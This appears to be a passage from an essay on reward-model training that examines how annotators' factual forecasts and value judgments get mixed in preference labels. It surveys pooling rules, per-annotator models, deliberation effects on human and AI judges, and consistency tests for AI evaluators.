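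Averaging in this way satisfies Gilboa and colleagues' restricted Pareto condition, which covers shared preferences between prospects whose odds everyone agrees on. A developer can switch to a different rule for pooling beliefs, or to the system's own forecast, without asking anyone new questions. The scale still involves one value judgment, because giving everyone the same distance between their best and worst results amounts to choosing how much weight each person gets.

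The forecasts and the values needn't come from the same people. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions and checks. He would choose annotators for their knowledge on questions of fact, and a representative group on politically contested questions. Pollsters could then supply the odds of a Yes win, and a cross-section of the public could judge how good or bad each result would be. Coyne leaves open how to weigh the dimensions against one another, but forecasts and values can be combined by expected utility, which weights the value of each result by its probability.

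People's ability to answer the two questions separately seems to depend on the subject. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators judged whether claims in chatbot answers were true and, separately, how important they were. When two more people relabelled 50 of the claims using the same evidence, all the labels matched on truth for 94% of them and on importance for 96%.

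The psychiatrists did much worse. They rated the likelihood and the severity of harm on separate scales, and the two ratings correlated at 0.914. Some of this correlation may be real, since a reckless reply can make harm both more likely and more severe. But Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists mostly reported one overall impression of risk. Unlike the fact-checkers, who had a passage of text to consult, the psychiatrists could not look up whether a stranger would act on a bad reply.

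Small errors in stated probabilities can also change which option a person appears to prefer. If Ann writes 80% when her choices fit 90%, her calculated value for the referendum falls from 90 to 80, below the compromise's. Developers should therefore collect the ordinary label as well and go back to people whose answers don't fit it. Collecting all this is expensive. The fact-checking labels cost about $7.50 per claim, nearly six times the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues give for an ordinary human label.

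### Informing annotators before they choose

A developer may prefer to keep the ordinary question and the same fitting method, but give annotators better information before they answer. If everyone ends up with the same forecast, Harsanyi's theorem applies and a weighted sum of their utilities satisfies both Pareto principles. If their forecasts only move closer together, the weighted sum may not satisfy both, though there should be fewer spurious agreements.

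Some developers already do a little of this. The guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, let human annotators search the web. Each pair of responses is also tagged for how objective and how controversial the question is. These tags could help a developer decide where background information is worth paying for.

Through discussion, annotators can learn what the others know, which they can't get from a search. The two people in Mongin's urn example would have learned from each other this way. But *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that deliberation works well only under certain conditions. Participants may need training in how to argue, they have to communicate collaboratively, and some groups are better matched than others.

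People who see one another's judgments may simply conform. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen among AI judges. Seven language models judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. One round of exchange raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous.

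Arguments explain little of the change. Judges who reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity that discussion did, and those who saw the others' verdicts without their reasons produced about 92%. Human panels may well behave differently, and the sample over-represents easy programs. Still, a developer can't tell how discussion changed a panel's answers without recording each member's private answer first.

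Information from an AI system needs similar care. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that annotators who reviewed labels suggested by a language model shifted their own labels toward the model's and saved no time. An assistant that shows Ann the latest polls is less likely to have this effect than one that recommends a response.

### One model for each annotator

When disagreement remains, the developer can fit a separate reward model for each person and choose the pooling rule openly. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, does this by learning a small set of shared reward functions and giving each annotator their own weights on them. Adding an annotator requires only a new set of weights, which earlier researchers estimated from as few as ten comparisons.

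Each individual model then ranks several candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman's main rule, instant-runoff voting, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. A response that every model ranks below the same alternative can't win, because it gets no first places while that alternative remains. Freedman has tested the method only on simulated annotators, with values meant to represent the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

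This kind of jury satisfies ex ante Pareto, so given only the referendum and the compromise, it would choose the referendum. Ann's personal model, like her labels, reflects both her forecast and her values. Personal models make the pooling visible, but they separate facts from values only if the developer trains them on described results or also asks annotators for forecasts.

Developers who can't train a separate model for each annotator can group annotators instead. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) cluster the written reasons behind labels by similarity and use a Bradley–Terry model that can score responses differently for each cluster. They treat the clusters as groups with shared values. But a written reason can contain a forecast, so two people with the same values and different expectations may end up in different groups.

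Some methods for handling difficult annotators would make things worse. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) fits a single reward for all annotators and a separate trust score for each one. If the score is negative, the model reverses that person's labels. This works well in their simulated robot-control tasks, where there is a right answer and most annotators know it. But Ann and Ben rank the two victories and the compromise in opposite orders. On a panel with three people like Ann, the method could easily misclassify Ben as a saboteur and count his reversed labels as support for a Yes victory.

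### Checking the reasons behind unanimous labels

A developer can act on Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity by asking annotators to explain each label in a sentence. Ann might write, "Yes would win, and it should." Ben might write, "No would win, and it should." A person or a language model then compares the explanations for each pair on which the annotators agree, and flags the referendum because Ann and Ben disagree about both which side would win and which side should.

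The flag should apply only when annotators contradict each other on both a fact and a value. If one annotator likes a response because it is short and another likes it because it is accurate, their reasons differ but don't conflict. Measuring how similar the reasons sound is not enough to detect a contradiction, because Ann's and Ben's sentences differ by one word and a clustering program might well group them together.

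Once the developer has flagged the pair, it is better to ask Ann and Ben the questions about results and forecasts, and to train on the pooled values of 50 and 83 instead of the original labels. Leaving the pair out of the training data doesn't make the reward model neutral about referendums, because the model will still extrapolate a score for response A from other responses, and that score may be higher than the compromise's.

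Using the flag this way puts Mongin's cautious principle into practice, because only agreements with shared reasons bind the system automatically. It also limits the cost. If reviewers flagged 2% of 10,000 comparisons and each follow-up cost $7.50, the follow-ups would add $1,500 to a labelling bill of about $13,000. Writing and checking the reasons would cost extra.

### Where facts and values won't come apart

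These designs all assume that annotators have forecasts and values to report, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives reason to doubt this. In that study, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The paper suggests repeating questions on another day, with different wording and in a different order, and giving less weight to answers that change. Reasons and stated probabilities need the same checks. Even consistent annotators may be answering different questions, since one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

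Annotators also can't foresee everything that might follow from a response. The third psychiatrist pointed out that evaluators don't know how isolated a user is, whom they might consult or what they will do next. A developer can add "something else" to the list of results, but nobody can say how good an unspecified result would be.

Some judgments are both factual and evaluative. Calling a reply harmful means predicting an effect and condemning it. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Two people could agree on every date but give different answers because they disagree about whose history the question concerns. Asking them for probabilities would be pointless, and the system would do better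 to mention both years.

Many comparisons don't require separating facts from values. When annotators disagree about length or format, the ordinary label is adequate because they can see everything relevant. The extra questions are worth asking mainly about advice that somebody might act on, when the results of following it are uncertain.

### AI evaluators

Replacing the annotators with a single AI evaluator removes the panel whose forecasts and values could cancel out, but the evaluator can still learn the same problem from the people it imitates.

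The usual evidence that AI evaluators are reliable is that they agree with people. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers scored 900 chatbot responses. OpenAI's o3 model had an agreement of 0.583 with their average score, while individual workers had an agreement of only 0.320 with the average of the others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models and crowd workers with human coders across 14 papers, and reports average agreement of 0.329 for the language models and 0.199 for the crowd workers. An evaluator that follows the average this closely is a cheap substitute for a panel, but if it faithfully imitates a panel like Ann and Ben, it will have the same inconsistent preferences.

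AI evaluators may also be poor at predicting where people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested models on five datasets and found that reasoning learned from tasks with checkable answers made them worse at predicting disagreement on the items where people disagreed most. A developer who used such a model to select contested prompts for human review would miss some of the prompts that most need it.

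Developers can test an AI evaluator, or any reward model, for the inconsistency. They have it compare the referendum with the compromise, and then each victory with the compromise. If it ranks the referendum above the compromise but both victories below the compromise, no forecast can justify its choice. The test takes only three comparisons and doesn't require anyone to know the true odds.

AI evaluators also make the more demanding designs practical. A developer can ask one for an explicit forecast, check its forecasts against events, and then ask it to rate each result against a written set of values. Somebody still has to supply those values. In Constitutional AI, as Coyne describes it, the designers supply the principles and the model provides evidence about how they apply. If Ann and Ben both sat on the committee that writes the principles, they could both vote for one that favours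 referendums because each expects to win them. The developer would then need to ask the committee for its forecasts and reasons.
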